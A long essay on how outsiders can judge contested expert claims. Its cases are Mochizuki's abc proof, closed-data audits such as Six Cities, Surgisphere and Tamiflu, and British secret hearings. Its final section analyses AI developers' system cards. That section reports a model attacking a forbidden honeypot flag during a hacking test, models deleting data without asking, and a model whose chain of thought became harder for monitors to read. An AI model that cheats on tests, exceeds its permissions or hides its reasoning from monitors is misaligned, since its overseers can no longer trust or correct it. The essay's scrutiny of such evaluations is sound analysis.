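The abc conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985, is about adding whole numbers. Take two positive whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and let *c* be their sum. Then multiply together all the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, using each prime once, and call the result *r*. For 4 + 5 = 9 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is 30, which is larger than *c*. This is the usual situation, but there are exceptions. For 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are the same, so *r* is again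 30, but *c* is 128. The conjecture limits how often *c* can be much larger than *r*. For every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums satisfy

$$c > r^{1+\varepsilon}$$

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages and used a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary. Few mathematicians could make sense of it. Workshops at Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 won over some attendees but left many others baffled.

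In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They left convinced that there was no proof. Their objection concerns Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, where Mochizuki compares quantities measured in different copies of the same mathematical structure. Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps track of how the copies correspond, the inequality he needs becomes empty. Very roughly, the error they alleged is like finding a surprising difference between two prices after forgetting to convert the currencies. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating as identical some copies that it must keep distinct. He agreed that their simplified version proved nothing, but said that it was not his argument.

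The papers came out in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki's own institute publishes. He was the journal's editor-in-chief, though the institute said he had taken no part in the decision to publish them. Scholze repeated the objection in a review later that year. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, has since claimed that the original proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix are wrong about why, and that he can repair it. In 2024 both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected his version.

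### Goldman's novice

Someone who knows no number theory might follow Hardwig's advice here and suspend belief. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought a novice could sometimes do better. Hardwig had written in 1991 that trust in an expert must be "at least partially blind". Goldman answered that a novice who lacks two opposing experts' reasons may still have his own reasons to think one expert's are better. He looked at five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and past record.

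Novices have difficulty judging experts' arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. Most of what matters in an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice also cannot tell how well the premises support the conclusion. But he can watch the debate, and if one expert answers every point while the other repeatedly has no answer, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

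In the abc dispute this test hardly works. Both sides have published answers, and Mochizuki's are much longer. Scholze and Stix think that he has never addressed their objection, while he thinks that he has explained their mistake many times. The novice can see that each side has produced something that looks like a rebuttal, but he would need to understand Corollary 3.12 to know whether it is one.

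Credentials are easier to look up. Goldman treats them as a record of what other experts thought, since a doctorate goes to someone who has mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials can show that someone belongs in the discussion, but they don't help much when both sides have excellent ones. Mochizuki had a Princeton doctorate at 23 and made his name by proving a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. Scholze won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, a few months after the Kyoto visit. Stix works in the branch of geometry that Mochizuki's theory grew out of.

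The novice can often find out about experts' interests too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a motive to distort the truth, the novice should lean towards the other. But a whole field can share a bias, perhaps because everyone in it depends on the same funding, and comparing its experts will not reveal that bias. Mochizuki clearly has more at stake than his critics do, and his choice of journal added to doubts about impartiality. Still, any critic who has publicly called his proof worthless also has something to lose by changing his mind.

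Goldman thought that past record might be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that novices cannot assess at one time ("esoteric") may be one they can check later ("exoteric"). His example is the prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on a particular day in April 2130. Most people can now only guess whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can tell that she has knowledge he lacks, without learning any astronomy. He can also place some trust in the people she trains or recommends. But the record can be hard to get. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

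Mathematical claims do occasionally become exoteric. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two Americans found by computer that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that Euler was wrong. But the abc conjecture allows finitely many exceptions for each ε, so no single sum could refute it, and checking any number of sums would not show that Mochizuki's proof is valid. Mochizuki and Scholze both have long records of correct theorems, but a novice knows this only because other mathematicians say so.

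Trubody (2015), in *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, objects that Goldman's grounds work only in fields whose members agree on the basics. He imagines a non-expert at a 2006 International Monetary Fund seminar, listening to the economists Nouriel Roubini and Anirvan Banerji disagree about whether a global recession was likely. Trubody argues that Goldman's grounds would leave this listener undecided or worse off, because economists have no dominant theory for telling good practitioners from bad ones. Number theorists do agree on the basics, including what a proof is, and they usually settle quickly whether someone has one. But the abc dispute shows that a novice can be stuck even in such a field if the experts cannot agree on what an argument means.

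### Ten experts who copy one another

People turn first to the number of experts on each side, which can be the most misleading of Goldman's five grounds. Suppose an expert judges a proof correct 80 per cent of the time when it is correct and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Her approval is then four times as likely if the proof is correct, so a novice who started at even odds should move to four to one, or an 80 per cent probability that the proof is correct.

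Now a second expert, *Y*, also says that the proof is correct. To find out what this adds, the novice should ask how much more likely *Y* was to agree with *X* if she was right than if she was wrong. Writing *H* for "the proof is correct", and *X* and *Y* for the two experts' approval, he should multiply his odds by

$$\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If *Y* repeats whatever *X* says, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is also 1. The odds stay at four to one, even if eight more people repeat *X*. If ten equally reliable experts had each judged the proof independently, the odds would have risen to 4¹⁰ to one, or more than a million to one.

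This can happen even when *Y* often disagrees with *X*. If he agrees with her 40 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1. His agreement can also be useful when he is not fully independent of her. Suppose he learned the proof from *X* but then checked it himself, and would approve it 90 per cent of the time if it was correct and 45 per cent of the time if it was not. The ratio is then 2, and the novice's odds double to eight to one.

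A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose *X* and nine copyists approve the proof, and two independent experts as good as *X* reject it. The novice should start with odds of four to one that the proof is correct and divide them by four for each rejection. That leaves odds of one to four, so the proof is probably wrong although ten of the twelve experts accept it. Goldman similarly would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on a few leaders.

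The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often learn from the same teachers, even if they never influence each other. Other philosophers have challenged his argument about numbers. The argument is also limited because its calculation assumes that the novice already knows how reliable *X* is. If he does not, and nine people with good judgement have each decided to follow her, their choice is a reason to consider her more reliable.

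Independent judgements on the abc proof are hard to count. Most of the mathematicians who endorse it learned the theory from Mochizuki or people close to him. Students can check what they are taught rather than just copy it, but they may also pick up their teacher's mistakes. The sceptics are far more numerous, but many of them have never studied the papers in detail and are relying on Scholze, so their views add little to his.

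Reports that several readers independently got stuck at the same step are better evidence than either count. In December 2017, before the Kyoto visit, the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad wrote that several people he did not know had contacted him after the Oxford workshop. Each had worked through the papers alone and got stuck at the proof of Corollary 3.12. They could not have been copying Scholze and Stix, who had not yet published anything. A correct but badly explained step might also have stopped them all, so this does not prove that the step is wrong, but it makes it less likely that Scholze and Stix had a misunderstanding that no one else shared.

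### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, was more optimistic about novices. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) she argued that citizens can judge scientists well enough for democratic purposes, and that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can do so easily. Her criteria cover four matters:

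- **Expertise.** A scientist who is active in the relevant field counts for more than one with a doctorate in another field, who in turn counts for more than a layman. The leaders of the field count for most.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, quotation out of context and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Responsibility.** A trustworthy scientist shares data, submits work to peer review and answers criticism. It counts against her if she goes on repeating a claim after others have refuted it, without replying to them.
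- **Consensus.** The novice should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. If they do not, or if the research is still at an early stage, he should suspend judgement.

Anderson's example was global warming, where the criteria work well. Several surveys of climate scientists and their papers had found overwhelming agreement that humans are warming the planet. A reader could find these surveys in an afternoon.

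She acknowledged that public opinion lagged well behind this consensus, which is a problem for the claim that the criteria are easy to use. A man who thinks global warming is a hoax can go through the same list and find a sceptic with a doctorate in physics, count government grants as a conflict of interest, and attribute the consensus to a clique. He needs the criteria more than anyone, but his existing opinion makes him likely to misapply them. To do better, he would have to know which doctorates are relevant and which journals have serious reviewers, and an ordinary education does not cover that.

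Most of the list is also little help in the abc dispute, but for a different reason. Everyone involved is a real expert, and nobody has a history of fraud. Mochizuki has answered his critics at length and received them in Kyoto, though he has declined invitations to lecture on the theory abroad. Consensus is more useful to the novice. No formal survey exists, but he can look at how number theorists write about abc. Outside a fairly small circle, they still call it a conjecture, and they say they are assuming it when a proof depends on it.

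### Cognitive islands

In the cases so far, the novice has had some evidence that can be judged without expertise. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) asked what happens when there is none. He calls a field obvious if outsiders can recognise its successes. A mechanic's customer can tell whether the car starts, and passengers can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. A field is subtle if only experts can tell good work from bad. Nguyen suggests number theory as a candidate, because he can't tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage.

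Outsiders can still check a subtle field if an obvious field relies on it. Few of us can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers use its results, and anyone can see that their reactors work. A field that outsiders can't check either directly or through another field is a cognitive island, where it takes an expert to recognise an expert. Nguyen thinks morality and art are the most likely examples. He adds that some fields, perhaps including high finance before the mortgage crash, are so hard to check that they behave like islands for a time.

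Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, argued that moral experts would be useless on such an island, because a novice could not recognise them and an expert would not need them. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are somewhere between novice and expert. A student's adviser may keep giving him arguments that he had not thought of but nearly always accepts on reflection. He has good reason to think that she knows more than he does, though he is using his own judgement throughout.

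But this method depends on the student's judgement being fairly good to begin with. Nguyen describes a trap, which he calls a runaway echo chamber, that can form under three conditions:

1. People rely on other experts to check and reinforce their own beliefs.
2. They choose those experts by using the same beliefs and abilities.
3. No check on failure works independently of those abilities.

A man with racist views looks for a wise adviser. Because he judges advisers by his own moral views, he picks another racist, who confirms those views and gives him better arguments for them. He becomes more confident in his views and uses them to choose his next adviser. If enough people like him find one another, they can form a community whose members think their views have been independently confirmed. Nguyen thinks this is worse than the echo chambers that broadcasters create by teaching their listeners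 to distrust everyone else, because it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

Nguyen found no good remedy. People could stop choosing their experts and let everyone influence them equally, but in computer models by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, this helped only if confident people also tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen concluded that if cognitive islands exist, runaway echo chambers are inevitable on them.

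"Inevitable" is too strong. The student with the good adviser gave up some wrong beliefs because he could recognise a better argument. Someone whose moral judgement is wrong about everything could not do this, but few people's judgement is that bad, and people raised among racists do sometimes change their minds. Members of a mistaken group may also disagree with one another or contradict themselves, and either can reveal an error without any outside test.

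Groups that are right can also meet the conditions. Good moral philosophers, for example, choose their advisers by their own moral judgement, so they meet all three if morality is an island. The fact that a group chooses its own experts therefore shows only that an error could persist there. Nguyen allows that there may be no perfect islands, and mathematics as a whole is not one, because engineers and physicists depend on it.

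Mochizuki's theory is more isolated than number theory as a whole. No engineer or physicist uses it, and hardly anyone outside Mochizuki's circle has built on it. Its defenders say that understanding it takes many months of study. That is reasonable for a hard theory, but it would be circular if they counted accepting Corollary 3.12 as the sign that someone had studied enough. An outsider could ask them whether anyone could understand the theory and still reject the proof. He should also ask the sceptics whether anyone could accept the corollary and still be thinking critically, since they might assume that no one could.

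### What a non-mathematician may conclude

A non-mathematician should not regard the abc conjecture as proved. A proof has to convince people who are competent to check it, and after more than a decade Mochizuki's has convinced few outside a small group. Outsiders can see this without deciding whether Scholze and Stix, two leading mathematicians, are right that a specific step fails. Publication in a refereed journal would normally be strong evidence, but this proof appeared in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute, three years after Scholze and Stix had identified the step they said failed.

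Difficulty alone does not explain the resistance to Mochizuki's proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. It was terse and hard, and he did little to promote it. By 2006, three teams of mathematicians who were not his students had written out the details, and experts accepted the proof. If Mochizuki's proof were correct, somebody outside his circle would probably have done the same by now. The comparison is imperfect because Perelman used methods that many geometers already knew, while Mochizuki's readers have to learn a new theory first.

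The outsider can therefore think it more likely than not that the proof fails, rather than suspend belief. He can also admit that a mathematician might change his mind by restating Corollary 3.12 in familiar terms.

Outsiders may eventually be able to settle the matter without trusting either side. In 2025 Mochizuki endorsed translating his theory into Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof. He presented this as a way to free mathematical truth from social and political pressure. Scholze would have little reason to object to the method, since he had earlier asked for volunteers to check one of his own theorems with Lean, and they succeeded. But the work would be enormous. A project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody seriously doubts, began in 2024 with funding for five years. By the end of 2025, nobody had produced a checked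 proof of Corollary 3.12.

A successful translation into Lean would be much more informative than a failed one. If the translators got stuck, Mochizuki could say they had misunderstood him, as he said of Scholze and Stix. If they finished, the sceptics would have little left to dispute, because the abc conjecture takes only a few lines to state and many people could confirm that Lean had checked the right statement. Anyone who hears in 2026 or later that a computer has confirmed the proof needs to know whether it checked the whole conjecture or only parts of the theory, and whether the translators assumed Corollary 3.12 rather than proving it. An experienced Lean user could answer both questions without understanding Mochizuki's theory.

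## Letting an inspector see closed data: four cases

Anyone can download Mochizuki's papers, but medical researchers and intelligence agencies withhold many of their files, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a woman who tells researchers in confidence how much she smokes can expect them not to publish it.

A common compromise is delegated inspection, where someone independent examines the closed evidence and reports to people who cannot see it. The woman with the locked box might refuse to lend the stranger her key but let a neighbour look inside. The stranger must then decide whether to trust the neighbour, so he is still judging people instead of evidence. The inspection helps him only if the neighbour would have told him about a blue marble.

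### The Six Cities study

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard, who had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, reported higher death rates in the more polluted cities. After allowing for smoking and other differences between people, they found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26 per cent higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. They linked the difference to fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues found a 17 per cent difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities, using data that the American Cancer Society had collected on more than half a million people.

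The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these two studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry and members of Congress wanted to see the data, and some argued that the public was entitled to any federally funded data. But the researchers had promised confidentiality to the people they studied. Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute, a research body that typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from the motor industry, to organise an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society then asked the institute to include the second study. The institute gave the job to a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

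The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes what the team found. Auditors first compared Harvard's computer files with a random sample of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. If a fraction *q* of all the records are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one wrong record is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

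A sample of 250 records has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one wrong record if one in a hundred is wrong, but only a 22 per cent chance if one in a thousand is. An audit of this size will therefore usually detect widespread errors but may well miss rare ones. The calculation assumes that the auditors choose the records. If the owner chooses them, the sample may be clean only because the owner picked records known to be correct.

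The auditors found few copying errors in the Harvard files. The main fault was a programming mistake that ended some people's follow-up too early and lost about 1 per cent of the observation time. Most of the loss was in two of the less polluted cities, so it could have biased the comparison, but correcting it barely changed the results. In the American Cancer Society's data, programming mistakes had left out 5,421 deaths among women. When Krewski's team included those deaths and 7,706 female former smokers who were also missing, the link with pollution became slightly stronger.

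Harvard's original air-quality database no longer existed, so the auditors had to infer which measurements the researchers had thrown out and why. The American Cancer Society study had no raw air-quality data, so Krewski's team compiled its own from government monitoring records and got essentially the same results.

Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations, which divided the death rate in the most polluted places by the rate in the least polluted. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The team got 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with Dockery's 1.26, and 1.18 for the larger study, compared with Pope's 1.17.

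These figures showed that the original researchers had calculated their results correctly, but most critics worried that people in polluted cities might be dying sooner for other reasons, which the researchers had not measured or had handled badly. To test this, Krewski's team tried many alternative models. Adding people's physical activity, lung function and marital status made no material difference, and adding facts about the cities, such as income, hospital beds and water hardness, generally made none either.

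Other changes did weaken the link between particles and mortality. Particle levels had fallen during the Six Cities study, and when the team allowed for this, the association dropped substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, the association shrank when the team included population change or sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. It also shrank when the team allowed for neighbouring cities tending to be alike, which means that 154 cities are not 154 independent pieces of evidence. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths.

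After this, it was hard to argue that the Harvard result came from invented data or careless arithmetic. It was harder to establish whether fine particles were causing the deaths, and the institute's own reviewers warned that no single study of this kind could do so.

### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a paper reporting that Covid-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs, were more likely to die in hospital. The data came from Surgisphere, a little-known Chicago company that said it held patient records from hospitals in many countries. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. According to CRSToday Europe, several major trials of hydroxychloroquine stopped immediately, and the World Health Organization suspended its own.

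Other researchers began to question the data almost at once. CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* describes an open letter in which more than 100 clinicians and scientists raised concerns and asked for an independent check. They had no access to Surgisphere's records and relied on what the four authors had published.

Desai's three co-authors, Mandeep Mehra, Frank Ruschitzka and Amit Patel, then arranged an inspection with his consent. The reviewers were to find out where the records came from, check whether the database was complete, and repeat the analysis. According to the three co-authors, quoted in TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*, the inspection failed because Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or an earlier audit report to the reviewers' servers, as this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers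 withdrew, and on 4 June the three co-authors retracted the paper.

The same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper that used Surgisphere data, on blood-pressure drugs. Its authors explained that "all the authors were not granted access to the raw data". MyJoyOnline found this puzzling because Desai was one of them, and he seemed to be saying that he could not see his own company's data. They may have meant only that some of them had no access. Either way, some of the authors were outsiders themselves, and a reader would have been wrong to assume that everyone on the distinguished list had seen the data.

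Surgisphere's refusal to satisfy reviewers whom its founder had agreed to is good evidence against its data, though it does not prove that the records were fake. Hospitals do impose confidentiality terms, and Harvard had given similar assurances to the people in its study. Harvard still let Krewski's team work with its data, under a written agreement that required a secure computing facility and the return or disposal of every copy. Surgisphere's reviewers could have worked on similar terms, and a company with genuine records would have had strong reason to arrange it.

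The retraction left open whether hydroxychloroquine worked. On 5 June, investigators running RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that the drug had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. They did not need Surgisphere's database, because anyone with enough patients could test the drug again.

### The Tamiflu reports

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of an influenza pandemic. Much of the evidence that it prevented serious illness came from a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, who pooled ten Roche-sponsored trials. They reported that, among patients with influenza, the drug reduced hospital admissions by 59 per cent and chest complications needing antibiotics by 55 per cent. Roche had never published eight of the ten trials in full.

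Tom Jefferson and his colleagues review medical evidence for Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of trials. In 2009 they tried to check Kaiser's figures but could not do so from published papers. They wanted the clinical study reports that drug companies write for regulators, which can run to thousands of pages for one trial. Roche promised that year to make full reports available. MDedge's *Convincing evidence of benefit lacking despite stockpiling* describes the four-year campaign that followed, in which the reviewers and the editors of the *BMJ* kept up public pressure on Roche and on GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of the similar drug zanamivir. The reviewers received the complete reports in late 2013.

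Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, drew on more than 160,000 pages about 46 trials. They found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but did not significantly reduce hospital admissions. Patients who took the drug had fewer reported cases of pneumonia, but the difference was not significant in the trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it. The drug caused nausea in about one extra adult for every 28 who took it.

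Roche rejected these conclusions, calling the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. One substantive disagreement was about which patients to count. Kaiser had counted only those whose tests confirmed influenza. Jefferson and his colleagues counted everyone who had entered the trials, partly because they suspected that the drug interfered with the antibody tests used to confirm infection. If it did, the patients with confirmed infections in the two groups were no longer comparable.

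In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, with funding from Roche, reanalysed the trials using individual patients' records, which the Cochrane reviewers did not have. They found 63 per cent fewer hospital admissions among infected patients who took the drug. Admissions were rare in both groups, so this meant about one fewer admission per hundred patients.

Both teams had seen far more than ordinary readers and still disagreed about what the trials showed. But Jefferson and his colleagues had posted the study reports online, so other researchers could read how each trial had diagnosed pneumonia and decide whether the method was good enough, rather than choose between the teams by reputation alone.

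### Secret evidence in British courts

The problem is harder for a court when the evidence is about a particular person. Since 1997 the British government has been able to show some immigration judges secret evidence that the person affected may not see, and Parliament later extended this "closed material procedure" to other cases. A government law officer appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for the excluded person rather than acting as a neutral investigator.

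The special advocate can talk freely to that person only before reading the secret material. After that he needs permission, in case he reveals some of it. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, decided in 2009 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, shows how this rule can harm a defence.

The government suspected AF, a dual British and Libyan national, of involvement in terrorism and restricted his movements under a control order. It openly accused him of links with Islamist extremists, and he showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. The rest of the case against him was secret. A judge found that AF's special advocates had done everything they reasonably could, but had been ineffective without instructions from him.

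Without instructions from their client, special advocates can still question a witness's reliability, look for contradictions and suggest innocent explanations, but they cannot supply facts that only the client knows. Suppose a secret informer says that the client attended a training camp in the first week of March. The advocate can ask whether the informer was paid, but has no way of knowing that the client spent that week in hospital with a broken leg.

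The European Court of Human Rights had used a similar example a few months earlier. It ruled that someone in this position must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, but need not know the sources or details of the evidence. In AF's case, the nine Law Lords accepted this ruling and held that the government had to tell him the gist of the case against him, however strong the secret evidence seemed. If it refused, it could not rely on that evidence. The government later revoked AF's order.

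The judges disagreed about whether the rule was good. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong and followed its decision only "with very considerable regret". He argued that evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that a small risk of error should not prevent the government from restraining dangerous people. Lord Justice Sedley, who had heard the case in the court below, thought it "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. He recalled how often a few minutes of well-informed questioning had discredited a witness who seemed perfect.

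Hoffmann may be right that such reversals are rare in ordinary trials, where the accused can answer the evidence. But the rate may be higher in secret hearings, which can also admit evidence that an ordinary court would exclude. Nobody can measure that rate if the people who might be able to rebut the allegations never hear them. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, thought experienced judges could often tell when disclosure would make no difference, but he still favoured the rule. He pointed out that a court needs only reasonable suspicion to uphold a control order, and that an innocent man may be able to explain facts that look suspicious.

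The right to a gist has limits. In March 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled that the police did not owe one to Fahad Ansari, a solicitor whose phone they had seized at Holyhead port and copied. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* explains that the judge thought the seizure had imposed no legal obligations on Ansari. The judge also rejected a sliding scale, holding that a person is entitled either to enough information to challenge the case effectively, even if disclosing it harms national security, or only to what the government can safely reveal.

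Special advocates have complained about how the system works. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) distinguishes the unfairness of any secret hearing from the additional unfairness of giving special advocates too little support. Rogerson (2024) reports that 25 special advocates told the attorney general in April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. The following month, the UK Government accepted several proposals from an official review, including formal recognition of a confidential channel between special advocates and the people they represent (*Closed material procedure*, 2024). McCullough, who had been a special advocate in the 2009 case, replied in *Washed-up* (2024) that he would not return without concrete measures.

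### When to trust an inspector's report

The person who owns the evidence should not choose the inspector. Harvard asked for an inspection but left the choice of inspector to the Health Effects Institute, which ruled out anyone who had worked on the original studies. Thirteen teams applied, and the panel that selected and supervised Krewski's team included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published criticisms of the research. General Motors, Mobil and the American Lung Association had people on an advisory board. Critics who help plan an inspection find it harder to dismiss the result, and they are likely to suggest tests that a neutral person would not think of.

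An inspector may be independent even if the owner appoints them, as the special advocates' refusal to take new cases suggests. But an outsider then needs evidence of independence, such as a record of reports that the owner disliked.

Control over publication matters just as much. Suppose an inspector approves 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Her approval is then 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Now suppose that the owner can hire up to five such inspectors, one after another, and publish only the first favourable report. If their mistakes are independent, an owner with a false claim will get a favourable report with probability

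$$1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

An owner with a true claim is almost certain to get an approval, so a published approval is now only about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. All the inspectors have been honest, but their approval has lost most of its value as evidence because readers never see the other reports.

The Health Effects Institute prevented this by promising beforehand to publish all the analyses and findings. Dockery and Pope could comment on the results in the same volume but could not block them. The Cochrane reviewers faced a different kind of control in 2009, when Roche offered them data if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept its existence secret. They refused. If they had signed, their readers would not have known that the agreement limited what the reviewers could say.

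No inspector sees everything, and a good report lists what is missing. Readers of the Six Cities audit can learn that Harvard's original air-quality database had disappeared and decide how much that matters. If an inspector only announces that the data are sound, readers can't tell whether she checked all the records or just those someone had selected for her.

She also needs the freedom to try analyses that the owner did not choose. If Krewski's team had only repeated Dockery's calculations, it would have reported 1.28 without discovering how much sulphur dioxide affected the result in the larger study. A special advocate lacks an important part of this freedom, because the most useful next step is often to ask his client a question, which he is not free to do.

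Finally, readers should receive as much of the evidence as the reason for secrecy allows. The Health Effects Institute published its methods and results, but the health records remained confidential, and some critics were never satisfied. In 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data from the same two studies. The owner may also claim at first that more must stay secret than is necessary. Baroness Hale, a Law Lord, observed in an earlier case that when courts push, the authorities often discover they can disclose more than they had thought.

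## What an AI developer's own safety report can establish

A company that develops large AI models holds most of the evidence about whether they are dangerous, and is often the only one to examine it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, a long document describing how the company tested the model and what it concluded. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, such as one in August 2026, which cover more than the properties of its models. Both are safety reports, in which a developer presents its own results and its own judgement of the risks.

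Most claims in a safety report are falsifiable. For example, "This model cannot plan a cyberattack" would be refuted if somebody got the model to plan one. But the developer decides who gets the access needed to test these claims.

### Who can check each claim

A reader can sort the claims in a safety report by who would be able to catch a mistake:

1. Results on the released model. Anyone who can use the model and obtain the test can repeat it.
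2. Results on unreleased versions, or with safeguards removed. Only people to whom the developer gives that version can repeat the test.
3. Claims about training, internal use and monitoring. Checking them takes the company's records or access to its staff.
4. Overall judgements of risk. Checking them takes all the other evidence, and also a standard for how much risk is too much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains all four. OpenAI published the card on 3 September, when it released Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

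One claim is that Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions. Anyone with access to Astra can run the test again, and readers without access can still check part of the calculation. Astra's raw score was 56.9, and its answers averaged 1,760 characters. OpenAI adds 2.99 points for every 500 characters by which the average falls below 2,000, so Astra gains 1.4 points. On 22 September OpenAI revised its HealthBench figures for Astra because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. An outsider who repeated the test before then could have found the mistake without the company's help.

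OpenAI also reports a test of whether its models cheat. The test uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag, as a honeypot, in a part of the testing system that the model had no permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Astra's result is more informative because Sol's attacks show that the test can detect cheating. But ordinary users cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI ran it without the public product's safeguards.

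Results on a safeguarded version may also reveal little about a less restricted one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone who sees Fable refuse a dangerous request learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do without them.

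OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought during training. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If OpenAI had rewarded Astra for reasoning that looked innocent, Astra might have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it was doing. Outsiders would need the training records to check OpenAI's statement. Even OpenAI's own staff, who have access to the records, are still investigating why Astra became better at controlling its chain of thought as training went on.

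The card's main claim about internal use comes from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step in a simulation. An automated monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. If each flag had been equally likely to fall on either model, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons, so luck is a poor explanation.

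Outsiders cannot see the tasks or check the monitor's judgments of them, but they can find a weakness by comparing two parts of the card. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and it also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. This probably does not explain the whole difference, since OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning.

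OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its own safety policy, and that it could still release the model widely with stronger safeguards. A reader could accept every figure in the card but disagree with the judgement about release, because the figures do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

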